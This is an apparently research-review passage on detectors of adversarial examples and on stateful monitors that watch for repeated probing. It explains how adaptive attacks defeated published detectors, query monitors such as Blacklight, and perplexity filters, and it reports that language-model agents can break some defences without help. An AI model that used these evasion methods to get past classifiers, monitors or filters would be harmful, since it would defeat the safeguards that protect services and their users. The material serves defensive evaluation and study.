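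Blocking some of the directions doesn't help much either. Suppose that a picture has 44 usable directions, each capturing 15% of the gradient's length, and that a defender filters out ten of them before the picture reaches the model. The part of the gradient that remains has

√(1 − 10 × 0.15²) ≈ 0.88

of its original length, so the attacker needs a perturbation only about 14% larger. Filtering out all 44 would remove about 90% of the gradient's length, but the model would then also be nearly blind to real differences in those directions. The gradient changes from one picture to the next as well, so a list of directions made for one may be of little use for another. Universal perturbations are the main exception, but a filter for one known pattern still leaves the attacker free to search for others.

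Shared structure helps a defender more when the attacker's choices are narrow. *PubDef* (2023) considers attackers who can only use perturbations generated on publicly available models. It suggests that these perturbations may lie in a low-dimensional space for a given picture, in which case training on a few of them would cover the rest, and it tested its defence on 264 combinations of source model and attack method. The approach can fail if the perturbations do not form such a space, and an attacker with direct access to the defended model doesn't have to rely on public models. By contrast, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) argues that testing a model fully against transferred attacks may be infeasible if testers have to find every region where two models' weaknesses overlap.

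### Which explanations allow a uniform defence

A uniform defence would be most plausible if all adversarial examples were defects of individual networks. A detector could then check whether a network's answer changes when the input is slightly rotated or differs from a second network's answer, and smoother training could prevent many of the defects. Measurements by Crawford and colleagues suggest that these methods would handle most of the smallest perturbations but almost none of those at the usual budget on an ordinary network.

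Non-robust features make a universal detector unlikely, because the perturbation contains the same kind of evidence that the model finds in ordinary pictures. They do allow a general repair, which is to stop the model from relying on them. This lowers accuracy, because the features are useful for classification. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, the adversarially trained network classified 87.8% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 94.1% for the ordinary one. Which features count as non-robust also depends on how much the attacker can change the picture and how that change is measured, so a repair for slight changes to every pixel may not work against a sticker.

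The account by Salvatore and colleagues points more clearly than the others to a single repair, which is to make a network's "cat" region as narrow as the set of real cat photographs. Most of the nearby pictures that attackers now find would then no longer count as cats, whatever search method the attacker used. The account does not include a method for training such a network. It also leaves room for a detector that rejects anything unlike a natural photograph, but the detector would have to define the limits of natural photographs very precisely, and Tramèr's theorem suggests that this would be about as hard as robust classification.

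Superposition also implies a common repair, since reducing the overlap between a network's features would weaken every attack. Gorton and Lewis expect this to reduce how much a network of a given size can represent. In their small models, however, vulnerability dipped when features shared neurons in opposite pairs, and models trained on attacks were often more robust than their amount of superposition would predict. The arrangement of the overlaps may therefore matter as well as their number, which offers some hope of making networks more robust with less loss of capacity.

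## Tests of detectors against attackers who know them

Designers of detectors have looked for signs of tampering in the picture, in the classifier's internal activity, and in how the classifier's answer changes when they disturb the picture slightly. Other researchers then redesigned the attacks to fool both the detector and the classifier, and measured how much protection the detector still provided.

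### What detectors look for

The most direct way to detect adversarial images is to train a second classifier on both ordinary and adversarial images. Its input can be either the image itself or the first network's inner-layer activations.

A detector can also measure how typical an input is. One method uses principal component analysis to write each picture as a sum of fixed patterns, starting with those whose amounts vary most across the training pictures. The detector treats a picture as suspicious if it contains an unusual amount of the last patterns. Another method compares the activity in the network's last hidden layer with the activity that training pictures of the same class produce.

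Other detectors disturb the input or the network and check whether the answer changes. They may blur the picture, add noise, or switch off some of the network's neurons at random (dropout). Their designers expect adversarial examples to be fragile because the attacker tuned each one to a specific picture and network.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, took ten detectors from seven papers and tested them mainly on handwritten digits and the colour photographs of CIFAR-10. They considered three attackers:

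- an unaware attacker, who makes adversarial examples for the classifier and does not know that a detector is there;
- a fully informed attacker, who knows the detector and its weights and searches for inputs that fool both models;
- a partly informed attacker, who knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data.

Carlini and Wagner first tested the ten detectors against an attacker unaware of them, because a detector that fails this test will also fail against attackers who know about it. They used their own attack, which looks for the smallest perturbation that works, instead of the weaker attacks that many designers had relied on. With this change alone, six of the ten detectors proved much less effective than people had believed. A detector that uses a network's inner layers caught 99% of simple attacks, but against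 the stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% and wrongly rejected 28% of ordinary pictures.

The fully informed attacker got past all ten. The researchers wrote a new loss for each detector where the attack needed one, so that the search would reduce the detector's suspicion along with the classifier's accuracy. Results for some of the detectors were:

| What the detector uses | Unaware attacker | Fully informed attacker (mean L2 change) |
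|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" label, digits | 98.5% caught | from 2.05 to 2.26 |
| Separate network, digits | 98% caught | from 2.05 to 2.31 |
| Inner layers, colour photographs | 81% caught | from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| 3 × 3 blur, digits | 80% no longer misread | no increase |
| Typical hidden activity, digits | caught (no rate given) | from 2.05 to 3.81 |
| Dropout, digits | 75% caught | from 2.05 to 3.68 |
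| Dropout, colour photographs | 95% caught | about five times larger, at 1.1 |

The blur was the easiest to defeat. Averaging each 3 × 3 block of pixels is equivalent to adding a layer at the front of the network, so the attacker adds that layer and runs the usual search.

### One detector from start to finish

The detector in the first row came from Grosse and colleagues. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt it as follows:

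1. Train an ordinary classifier on the ten digits.
2. Make an adversarial example from every training picture.
3. Give all of these examples an eleventh label, "adversarial".
4. Train a new network on the original pictures and the adversarial examples together.

They then attacked the ordinary classifier, using test pictures that neither network had seen, and passed the altered pictures to the new network. It labelled 98.5% of them "adversarial" and gave about half of the rest their correct digit. Fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded, which would have seemed an excellent result if testing had stopped there.

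The fully informed attacker runs the same search on the new network. To get a 3 classified as an 8, the search raises the score for "8" until it beats every other label, including "adversarial". The attack succeeded every time. The mean change grew by about 10%, or roughly two extra brightness levels per pixel on average. Although the new network had learned to recognise pictures that fooled its predecessor, the search found others that fooled it.

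When the detector is a separate network, the attacker has to combine the two models. Carlini and Wagner did this for a similar detector by Gong and colleagues. They gave the classifier an artificial eleventh score, equal to

(D + 1) × (the highest digit score),

where D is positive if the detector considers the picture adversarial and negative if it does not. Suppose that an altered 3 scores 10 for "8" and 7 for "3", and that D is 0.5. The eleventh score is then 15, which beats "8" by 5, so the system rejects the picture. The search keeps adjusting pixels until, say, D is −0.2. The eleventh score is now 8, "8" leads by 2, and the picture has fooled both models. The formula keeps the detector's contribution on the same scale as the digit scores, which lets one setting of the search balance the two.

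Both detectors failed on colour photographs, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade them. To catch 70% of attacks, they had to reject 40% of ordinary photographs.

### Signatures that came from the data

Carlini and Wagner found that a detector based on principal components was relying on the black borders of the MNIST digit images. It flagged adversarial digits because they had much larger values in the last components than ordinary digits did. The last 74 components consist almost entirely of border pixels, which are almost always exactly black in ordinary digits because the dataset's creators centred each digit on a larger black square. A standard attack changes these pixels slightly, but an attacker can leave the last components unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, the researchers found no detectable difference between adversarial and ordinary images.

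A detector that checked for unusual activity in the hidden layer also worked only on digits. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial picture looked more typical than the original 80% of the time. A statistical test that compared whole groups of pictures could not tell 100 adversarial digits from ordinary ones, or 10,000 adversarial colour photographs from the originals, even though the attacker had not tried to evade it.

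The dropout detector held up best. It runs the picture through the network 30 times with different neurons switched off and measures how much the answers vary:

U = average of ‖F‖² − ‖average of F‖²,

where F is the list of probabilities from one run. If all 30 runs agree exactly, U is 0. If 29 runs are certain of "8" and one is certain of "3", U is about 0.064, already above the detector's threshold of 0.02.

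Carlini and Wagner's first attack on it used an artificial eleventh score again, and the detector still caught 60% of the resulting pictures. Because U depends on probabilities instead of logits, the search had the same difficulty as the probability-based versions of their original attack. They then dropped U from the attack. Instead, they fixed several versions of the network, each with different neurons switched off, and searched for a picture that every version would give the target label. U is small when all the versions agree. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

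The detector still forced attackers to use larger perturbations, which people might begin to notice on digits. On CIFAR-10, the perturbations grew fivefold but remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", and considered randomness the most promising direction for future work.

### Thirteen defences, thirteen analyses

By 2020, nearly every new defence came with a test against an adaptive attack built by its designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether these tests were good enough. They chose thirteen defences from leading conferences, some of which reject suspicious inputs while others try to classify them correctly. They got around all thirteen, though a few defences kept part of their robustness. Twelve of the thirteen design teams replied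 and confirmed the results. No single attack would have worked against every defence.

The first defence, k-Winners-Take-All, makes the gradient useless. In each layer it keeps only the strongest signals and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can alter which signals survive, so the loss jumps by unpredictable amounts. The gradient measures only the slope between jumps, so an attacker can't use it to predict the loss beyond the next one. The designers reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues kept the usual goal, a wrong label, but estimated the slope by averaging over 20,000 random changes to the picture. This smoothed out the jumps, and robust accuracy fell to 0.16%.

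The second defence, a detector called *The Odds are Odd*, leaves the gradient intact. It adds noise to the input and measures how far the predicted label's lead over its rivals falls. Suppose that an ordinary picture's lead falls from 6 to 5, and that the detector rejects any drop above 2. PGD makes the wrong label's lead as large as it can, so the lead might fall from 20 to 9. An attack that seeks the smallest change stops at the decision boundary, where the lead might fall from 0.1 to −4. The detector rejects both because the drops, 11 and 4.1, are above 2.

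The detector's designers had already tried PGD averaged over random noise, but few of its attacks got through because the search still gave the wrong label an abnormally large lead. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary picture of another class, recorded the network's scores for every label, and altered the picture under attack until its scores matched. The altered picture was neither classified too confidently nor too close to the decision boundary. The designers had claimed a detection rate of 71.4% at an L∞ budget of 8/255. The new attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of its results, or 10% in a more elaborate version with ten sources of noise. When the researchers also averaged the matching goal over noise, the detector caught none.

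The two attacks solved different problems, each present in only one of the defences. The score-matching attack relies on the gradient, so in its plain form it would have stalled on the abrupt steps in k-Winners-Take-All.

Even two closely related detectors fell to different attacks. *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* proposes a detector that rejects a picture if noise changes the model's output too much or if a gradient search needs too many steps to change the label. To pass, a picture must be stable under noise but not too far from the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues made an adversarial example that the model misclassified with high confidence, then used binary search between it and the original to find a point that passed both tests. On CIFAR-10, the classifier got every adversarial picture wrong and the detector caught none of them.

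One detector kept a meaningful part of its protection. It uses a separate model for each class, each trained on adversarial examples. At a 5% false-positive rate, a better attack lowered robust accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in the other. Adding search steps and restarts lowered it by only about one more percentage point. Tramèr and colleagues at first expected this defence to survive, and they found its original test well designed except for a loss function that wasted part of the search on irrelevant classes.

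### Can software design the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" and that people must design them for each defence. They based this partly on the results of AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks. It was tested on four of the defences they studied and only partly broke two that they broke completely. It could not be applied directly to many of the others, including the detectors, because it cannot account for rejected inputs. They also argued that for any fixed attack, someone can build a weak defence that happens to stop it.

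A language model that reads a defence's code and writes a new attack for it is not a fixed tool, so that argument does not rule it out. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested how well such systems do without human help. They collected real defences from research and a set of simpler ones that resemble homework exercises:

| | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
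|---|---|---|
| The agent that the researchers designed | 75% | 13% |
| A stronger language model | 54% | 21% |

These results show that software can break some real defences by itself, but they also suggest that most still needed an expert to break them in 2025. The model that did better on real defences did worse on the exercises, so success on tidy problems is a poor guide to success on research code. The figures cover defences against adversarial examples in general, with no separate rate for detectors. They date from March 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since, so 21% is more likely to understate than overstate what software can now do.

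If software takes over this work, a defender can no longer count on a shortage of experts. Designers could also use the software to run many adaptive attacks on a detector before publishing it.

### Consistency in speech and probability in text

One of the thirteen defences protects speech recognisers. It transcribes the first part of a recording separately and compares the result with the beginning of the full transcription. For ordinary speech, the two nearly match. An adversarial recording depends on the whole perturbation, so transcribing its first half alone may produce nonsense.

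The attacker can search for changes that make the full recording produce the chosen sentence and also make its first part produce the beginning of that sentence. The detector cuts the recording at a random point, so Tramèr and colleagues required success at a quarter, half and three quarters of the recording at once, which was enough to make the attack work at points in between. Their attack fooled both the recogniser and the detector every time. The median of the largest change to each recording rose from 41 to 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels.

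The detector's designers had tried nearly the same attack and found that it often failed, even with no limit on the size of the perturbation. That result was a warning sign, because an attacker who can replace the whole recording should always succeed eventually. Tramèr and colleagues suspected a fault in the test, but the designers had not released their attack code, so nobody could check for one.

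A natural way to detect attacks on text is to measure how improbable the wording is. A language model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. If every word in a message has a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity is 20. A string of random words, each with a probability of 1 in 50,000, has a perplexity of 50,000, so a simple threshold would catch it.

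An attacker can hide an improbable string from a perplexity check by surrounding it with ordinary text. Ten random words among 90 ordinary ones raise the perplexity of the whole message to only about 44. The defender can check short stretches separately, but this raises the false positive rate because names, computer code and unusual dialects are also improbable in short stretches. The attacker can also restrict the search to words that are probable in their context. Natural-sounding triggers already exist for text classifiers, but requiring natural wording rules out many candidate strings, so a perplexity check may still make the search longer. Chatbot developers mostly rely on filters that check what the user is requesting rather than how probable the wording is.

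### Detectors of 2026

Recent designers know this history, but the attackers in their tests still vary widely in skill. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained their detector on the kind of attack it was likely to face. An ordinary classifier labels each picture, and a second network, the verifier, estimates how probable that label is. The system rejects the picture if the estimate is too low. The researchers repeatedly made examples that fooled both the classifier and the current verifier, then trained the verifier to give those examples their original labels.

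They attacked the finished system with full knowledge of both networks, at a false positive rate of about 5%. The shares of successful attacks on the classifier that also got past the verifier were:

| Pictures | L∞ budget of 8/255 | L2 budget of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 57% | 96% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 57% | 95% |
| STL-10 (larger photographs) | 51% | 38% |

The verifier improves on four older kinds of detector, which let through 97 to 100% of the L∞ attacks designed for them. Nearly all of the gain comes from training on attacks. On CIFAR-10, leaving out this training raised the share of attacks that got through from 54% to 99.8%. The researchers also guided the training with "activation signatures", patterns of internal activity meant to separate real members of a class from attacks that imitate it. The signatures helped the verifier classify ordinary CIFAR-10 images, but a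 version without them caught more attacks.

The verifier had trained only on L∞ attacks, which may explain its weakness against L2 attacks on the first two datasets. The budgets also differ in size. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of only about 1.7, so the L2 attacker could make larger changes by that measure. STL-10 pictures in their original form contain nine times as many values, and the same change gives a distance of about 5.2. The L2 budget would then be the tighter one on STL-10, which is consistent with the lower figure.

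The CIFAR-10 result is believable partly because it is modest. If 57% of L∞ attacks succeed, robust accuracy can be at most about 43%, which is well within the range suggested by the equivalence between detection and classification.

*AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) reports far better results for a detector that protects small models on microcontrollers, the cheap chips in household and industrial devices. The detector uses a resistor in the supply line to record the chip's power use while the model's last layer runs. Software compares this trace with traces from ordinary inputs of the predicted class, and rejects the input if the difference is too large to be chance. In tests on digits, colour photographs and spoken keywords, the detector missed 40 attacks among 318,400 inputs and produced no false positives.

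Paul and Zuzak tested an attacker who knew the method and its threshold. This attacker started with a large perturbation and reduced it until the detector no longer flagged the picture. In 500 trials of each attack, the classifier always labeled the picture correctly again by the time it passed. But the attacker changed only the strength of a standard attack and never searched for a perturbation that would produce a normal power trace. A comparable test of *The Odds are Odd* would have varied only the strength of PGD and missed the attack that matched another picture's scores.

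The power trace appears to depend on the activity in the last layer. In the digit tests, attacks that turned a 0 into a 6 produced activity unlike that of ordinary zeros, and their power traces differed from those of ordinary sixes. An informed attacker would try to copy the activity of an ordinary 6. No one has tested whether the power trace would then look normal, and noise in the measurements might make the copying harder. The 99.98% detection rate therefore applies only to attackers who do not try to imitate ordinary activity.

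### When evading the detector weakens the attack

A detector would be hard to defeat if attackers could evade it only by giving up the attack. Chen, Ji and Guo (2026), in *Attacking the Trusted Imagination*, claim to have found such a case in robots that use world models. A world model predicts the next few moments from the current camera image, and a planner or safety check may rely on that prediction. The attacker alters the image slightly to spoil the prediction.

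The detector uses the world model's ability to clean up noisy predictions. It adds a little noise to the predicted frames and measures how strongly the model corrects them. A natural prediction needs little correction. Chen and colleagues argue that spoiling a prediction means pushing it away from natural futures, which is what the detector measures.

They tested this with an attacker who balances the two goals, using a weight λ for avoiding detection. Damage is 1 minus the similarity between the predictions with and without the attack. The detector's score is its AUC, the chance that it finds a random attack more suspicious than a random ordinary input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

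| Weight on evasion (λ) | Damage to the prediction | Detector's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.279 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.241 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.064 | 0.06 |

Damage and detection fall together, but at different rates. At λ = 2, the attack keeps 56% of its original damage, while the detector usually scores the attacked prediction as less suspicious than an ordinary one. At some λ between 0.5 and 2, the detector must do no better than chance while the damage is still at least 0.156. In another of the paper's experiments, a check on the prediction failed once damage passed 0.1. The table therefore shows that evading the detector reduces the damage, but it does not support the paper's stronger conclusion that an attacker can't both cause damage and evade detection.

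The evidence also comes from only four simulated tasks. Chen and colleagues cut a robot planner's successes from 11 in 20 to 1 in 20, but they did so on a different world model and without the detector. Nobody has yet measured whether the attack that evades the detector would make a robot fail.

An attacker should be unable to evade a detector and still do damage when the detector measures the harm itself. If predictions are harmful exactly when they are unnatural, making a prediction look natural also makes it harmless. This breaks down when a wrong answer can look normal. For example, a cat picture that produces the scores of an ordinary dog picture does full damage and arouses no suspicion. A robot faces the same problem if an attacker can replace one natural predicted future with another. When Chen and colleagues aimed for the predicted future of a different scene, the decoded frames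 still showed the original scene, and the attack fooled a checking program in none of eight attempts. When they kept the scene and changed only the instruction, the attack fooled the program in all five attempts.

### Attackers who know less

An attack with full knowledge shows that evasion is possible, but not how often a less informed attacker would succeed. Carlini and Wagner also tested a partly informed attacker, who trained a copy of the defended model on separate data, attacked the copy, and tried the results on the original. Against the detector with the eleventh label, 98% of attacks worked, with a mean change of 5.3, compared with 5.1 for the same kind of attack on an undefended network. Against the dropout detector, 90% worked, or 98% with a 15% larger change. An attacker with only 5% of the training data could attack the detector based on typical hidden activity as effectively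 as one with full knowledge. Keeping the detector's weights secret therefore added little protection in these tests.

But this attacker still knew what kind of detector to copy and had suitable data to train it. Outsiders who can only send pictures to a service may not know that it has a detector, and may be unable to tell a rejection from an ordinary error. None of these tests measures how many queries they would need or how many of them would give up, and a service that compares each query with earlier ones would be harder still to attack. The results for unaware attackers suggest that a detector can stop people who reuse published attacks without changing them. How useful that is depends on how many real attackers work this way, which laboratory tests can't measure.

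### False alarms when attacks are rare

Even a detector that nobody evades can be impractical if attacks are rare. Suppose that a service receives ten million pictures, of which one in 100,000 is adversarial. That makes 100 attacks and 9,999,900 ordinary pictures. A detector that catches every attack and has a false positive rate of 1% raises 100 true alarms and 99,999 false ones. In general, the share of alarms that are real is

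t·p / (t·p + f·(1 − p)),

where p is the share of inputs that are attacks, t the share of attacks caught and f the false positive rate. Applied to the same ten million pictures, it gives:

| Detector | True alarms | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches all attacks, 1% false positives | 100 | 99,999 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Extra label on colour photographs (70%, 40%) | 70 | 3,999,960 | 1 in 57,000 |
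| 2026 verifier on CIFAR-10, L∞ attacks (21.5%, 1%) | about 22 | 99,999 | 1 in 4,700 |
| Catches all attacks, 0.001% false positives | 100 | 100 | 1 in 2 |

Carlini and Wagner recommend that designers report how many attacks a detector catches at a false positive rate of 1%. This makes detectors easy to compare, but a service that receives few attacks would need a rate about a thousand times lower for half its alarms to be real. The acceptable rate also depends on what happens after a false alarm. Asking someone to take another photograph is a small nuisance, but sending 100,000 pictures to human reviewers to find 100 attacks is rarely worthwhile.

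A second detector can reduce false alarms if the service acts only when both detectors flag a picture. If each has a false positive rate of 1% and their errors are independent, both will flag about one ordinary picture in 10,000, which leaves 1,000 false alarms in the example. The real number would be higher because an unusual but harmless picture is likely to trigger both detectors. An attacker would also need to evade only one of them.

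Very low false positive rates are also hard to verify. Even if all 318,400 inputs in the AdvScan test had been ordinary, zero false alarms would be consistent with a true rate of nearly one in 100,000. At that rate, about half the alarms in this example would be false.

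## Tests of systems that watch for repeated probing

An image that fools a classifier may look ordinary on its own, but an attacker usually sends many near-identical queries to find it. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) found that successive attack queries on ImageNet were, on average, 20 to 380 times closer together than two randomly chosen photographs. A stateful detector, called a monitor here, records past queries and looks for such clusters.

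### How a monitor compares queries

Most monitors follow roughly the same steps:

1. Convert each query into a fingerprint, a compact summary that barely changes when the picture changes slightly.
2. Compare it with the stored fingerprints of earlier queries, either from the same account or from all accounts.
3. If too many are too close, reject the query or close the account. Otherwise, return the model's answer.
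4. Store the new fingerprint for later comparisons.

Suppose that a monitor averages the distances to the three nearest earlier queries from the same account, and flags any query whose average is below 1.4:

| Sender | Three nearest distances | Average | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tourist with holiday photographs | 2.1, 2.6, 2.8 | 2.5 | answered |
| Attacker | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.4 | flagged |
| Attacker who disguises each query | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 | 1.5 | answered |
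| Security camera sending video frames | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.3 | flagged |

Raising the threshold to 1.6 would catch the disguised attacker but would also flag more honest users. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) proves upper limits on the detection rate for a broad class of fingerprints, so designers can't avoid this trade-off just by adjusting the threshold.

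### Closing the attacker's accounts

Chen, Carlini and Wagner built the first monitor of this kind for adversarial examples in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019). A neural network reduces each CIFAR-10 picture to 256 numbers. They trained it to give similar numbers to a picture and its rotated, shifted or brightened copies, and different numbers to unrelated pictures. For each new query, the monitor averages the distances to the 50 nearest queries in the account's history and flags the query if the average falls below a threshold. They set the threshold so that the monitor would flag 0.1% of the training pictures if someone sent them in random order.

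When the monitor flags a query, the service closes the account and the attacker has to open another. The number of detections is therefore roughly the number of accounts that one adversarial example costs:

| Attack | Success rate | Average queries | Detections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimation from labels | 100% | 325,200 | 6,377 |
| Boundary walk | 100% | 14,720 | 288 |
| Gradient estimation, random brightness changes | 55% | 13,500 | 264 |
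| Gradient estimation, disguise by a trained network | 76% | 13,400 | 97 |
| Untargeted attack through a substitute model | 14% | 8,192 | 82 |

The monitor needs 50 earlier queries before it can flag one, and it clears the history after each detection. It can therefore flag at most one query in every 51, as *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out. The boundary walk reached that limit, with about 289 detections in 14,720 queries, and so did the attack with random brightness changes. The trained disguise avoided nearly two thirds of the possible detections. It would have avoided almost all of them against a monitor that compared raw pixels, since that comparison produced only 12 detections.

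Chen and colleagues also estimated the cost of an attack from a single account, assuming the attacker knows when to stop before each detection. If the service keeps every query for 100 hours, avoiding 97 detections by waiting takes more than a year. If it keeps only the last 10,000 queries, the attacker can push out the old ones with unrelated pictures, but the attack then takes about 970,000 queries in total. At $1.50 per thousand, that costs about $1,500, compared with $20 for the best attack on an unmonitored service.

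### Rejecting the queries instead

Li and colleagues assumed that attackers can open as many accounts as they like. Their monitor, Blacklight, therefore compares each query with those from every account, and rejects suspicious queries without closing the account. It makes a fingerprint as follows:

1. Round the colour values to steps of 50 levels, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. Cut the picture into overlapping strips of 20 values. A CIFAR-10 picture gives 3,053 strips.
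3. Turn each strip into a number with a one-way hash, a scrambling function that nobody can practically reverse and that gives a completely different number if the strip changes at all.
4. Keep the 50 largest numbers.

Blacklight rejects a query if more than 25 of its 50 numbers match those of any earlier query. If an attacker changes 30 well-separated colour values by enough to survive the rounding, about 600 of the 3,053 strips change, because each value belongs to about 20 strips. Close to 40 of the 50 numbers still match, so Blacklight rejects the query. The hash includes a secret random value, so the attacker can't calculate which strips determine the 50 numbers.

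In tests with five attacks on digits, road signs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Blacklight detected every attack, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. It usually flagged an attack within seven queries, though it needed between 19 and 48 to flag the boundary walk. It also flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures. The service deletes its stored fingerprints of past queries once a day, so a patient attacker can stop after each rejection and resume the next day. At that pace, the fastest attack would still have needed 1,092 days.

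The same paper reports that the 2019 monitor flagged less than 2% of attack queries and failed to stop 78 to 100% of attacks. The flag rate could not have been much higher, because the monitor flags at most one query in 51, or 1.96%. It relies on closing accounts to stop attacks, so this comparison mainly shows how it performs when attackers can open new accounts for free.

Blacklight detected fewer attacks when attackers could make larger changes. When the limit on changes was four times the usual size, it detected only 40% of boundary walks and 40% of HopSkipJump attacks. Reducing the required matches from 25 to 15 raised detection of boundary walks to 95% but did not help against HopSkipJump. It also raised the false positive rate to 0.74%.

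### Attackers who learn from rejections

Every rejection also gives the attacker information about what the monitor considers similar. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, adapted six attacks to use this information and tested them on four monitors, which remained active throughout. The success rates against Blacklight were:

| Pictures | Six original attacks | Six adaptive versions |
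|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 81–99% |
| ImageNet | 0% | 38–100% |
| CelebA-HQ (faces) | 0% | 73–100% |

For each monitor on every dataset, at least one attack succeeded 98% of the time or more. One attack on CIFAR-10 needed about 1,500 queries to evade detection, instead of 900. Evasion was also cheap, adding from less than $1 to about $18 in fees per adversarial example. These fees do not include new accounts. A service that closed accounts after repeated rejections would make the attack more expensive, because the attacker learns from rejected queries.

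The results were less one-sided when attackers wanted a particular wrong label and saw no confidence scores. On ImageNet, these attackers beat Blacklight half the time, averaging 27,620 queries per success with one attack and 37,924 with another. On faces, the better of the two attacks succeeded 93% of the time.

Feng and colleagues defeated the 2019 monitor without sophisticated evasion. They ran the original attacks and changed accounts when necessary, using between 2 and 21 accounts. HopSkipJump, aiming for a chosen class, needed 21, compared with 288 for the boundary walk in 2019. The two tests measured distance differently, but most of the drop comes from faster attacks.

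Adjusting the monitors did not restore their protection. A stricter version of Blacklight raised false positives from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. Running Blacklight together with another monitor left success rates between 63% and 95%. Feng and colleagues also considered answering suspicious queries with random labels, which would make rejections harder to recognise. But if the random label for an unaltered picture is wrong, the system has made a mistake without the attacker having to change the picture.

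In a small test on text, Blacklight cut TextFooler's success rate from 100% to 0%, but an adaptive attack raised it to 78%. That attack altered a fifth of the words on average, so some of its successes may have changed the meaning of the text.

### Looking at the order of the answers

Newer monitors use evidence besides similarity. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) describes a monitor that collects similar queries, using a looser threshold and randomised fingerprints, and then examines how the model's probabilities change from one query to the next. An attacker chooses each query in response to earlier answers, so the probabilities should follow a pattern over time. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in the frames of an ordinary surveillance video, even though the frames look alike.

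They report detection rates of up to 100% with at most 6% false positives, compared with 97% detection and 42% false positives for an existing monitor. They also report that their monitor withstands the adaptive attack of Feng and colleagues. That attack was designed against monitors that look only at similarity, so an attacker who also disguises the order of the queries would be a harder test. The assumption about video may not always hold, because the model's confidence in "car", for instance, may rise steadily as a car drives towards a camera. A 6% false positive rate is also still high for a service that receives few attacks.

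### The price of a flagged query

Many services penalise users for forbidden content without comparing queries at all. If someone repeatedly uploads pictures that a nudity filter blocks, the platform may suspend the account. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that researchers should therefore stop ranking attacks by total queries alone. They write the attacker's cost as

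cost = (all queries × base cost) + (flagged queries × penalty),

where a flagged query is one that the classifier itself labels as forbidden. In their tests of existing label-only attacks, at least half of the queries were flagged. The following medians are for ImageNet, with the picture's original class treated as forbidden:

| Attack | Total queries | Flagged queries |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 9,731 | 4,975 |
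| Boundary walk | 4,555 | 3,843 |
| Sign-OPT | 2,873 | 1,528 |
| HopSkipJump | 1,752 | 953 |
| OPT, redesigned | about 1.7 million | 686 |

The four original attacks rank in the same order in both columns, but the order changes once an attacker redesigns them to avoid penalties. OPT, an early attack that measures the distance to the decision boundary in many directions, then moves from last place to ahead of the original HopSkipJump. The redesigned OPT approaches the boundary in small steps from the permitted side. With 10,000 possible positions, a binary search finds the boundary in about 14 queries, about half of them flagged. The step-by-step search may take thousands of queries, but only the last is flagged.

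The redesigned OPT is cheaper than HopSkipJump only if a flagged query costs more than about 6,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues estimate a ratio of between 1,000 and 10,000 from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, so the redesign may or may not be cheaper. The advantage is clearer for RayS, an attack that limits the largest change to any pixel value. Against a commercial nudity detector, the original RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while a redesigned version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If a platform restricted each account after seven violations, the redesign would reduce the number of accounts the attacker needs from 25 to 12.

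The redesigned attacks avoid penalties for forbidden content by sending more near-identical pictures, which similarity monitors are designed to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test their attacks against such monitors, so it remains unclear how difficult it is to avoid both the penalties and detection.

### What monitoring misses and what it gains

If an attacker prepares an adversarial example entirely on another model, the service receives only the finished picture, so its monitor has no series of similar queries to detect. Such attacks transfer unreliably, but an attacker may need only one success. Chen and colleagues therefore combined their monitor with a model trained on adversarial examples made for other models. This cut the success rate of one transferred attack from 59.1% to 16.4%, but it raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 7.8% to 14.6%. They also note that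 an attacker who would accept any mistake doesn't need to search for an adversarial example. A classifier with 92% accuracy already gets about one ordinary picture in 13 wrong.

A monitor that keeps a separate history for each account cannot connect queries that an attacker spreads over many accounts. A shared history solves this problem but can cause false alarms when unrelated customers send the same popular picture. Video frames, bursts of photographs and repeated uploads after a failed connection also produce near-duplicates. The low false positive rates of the 2019 monitor and Blacklight were measured on collections of mostly unrelated pictures, so real traffic would probably trigger more false alarms.

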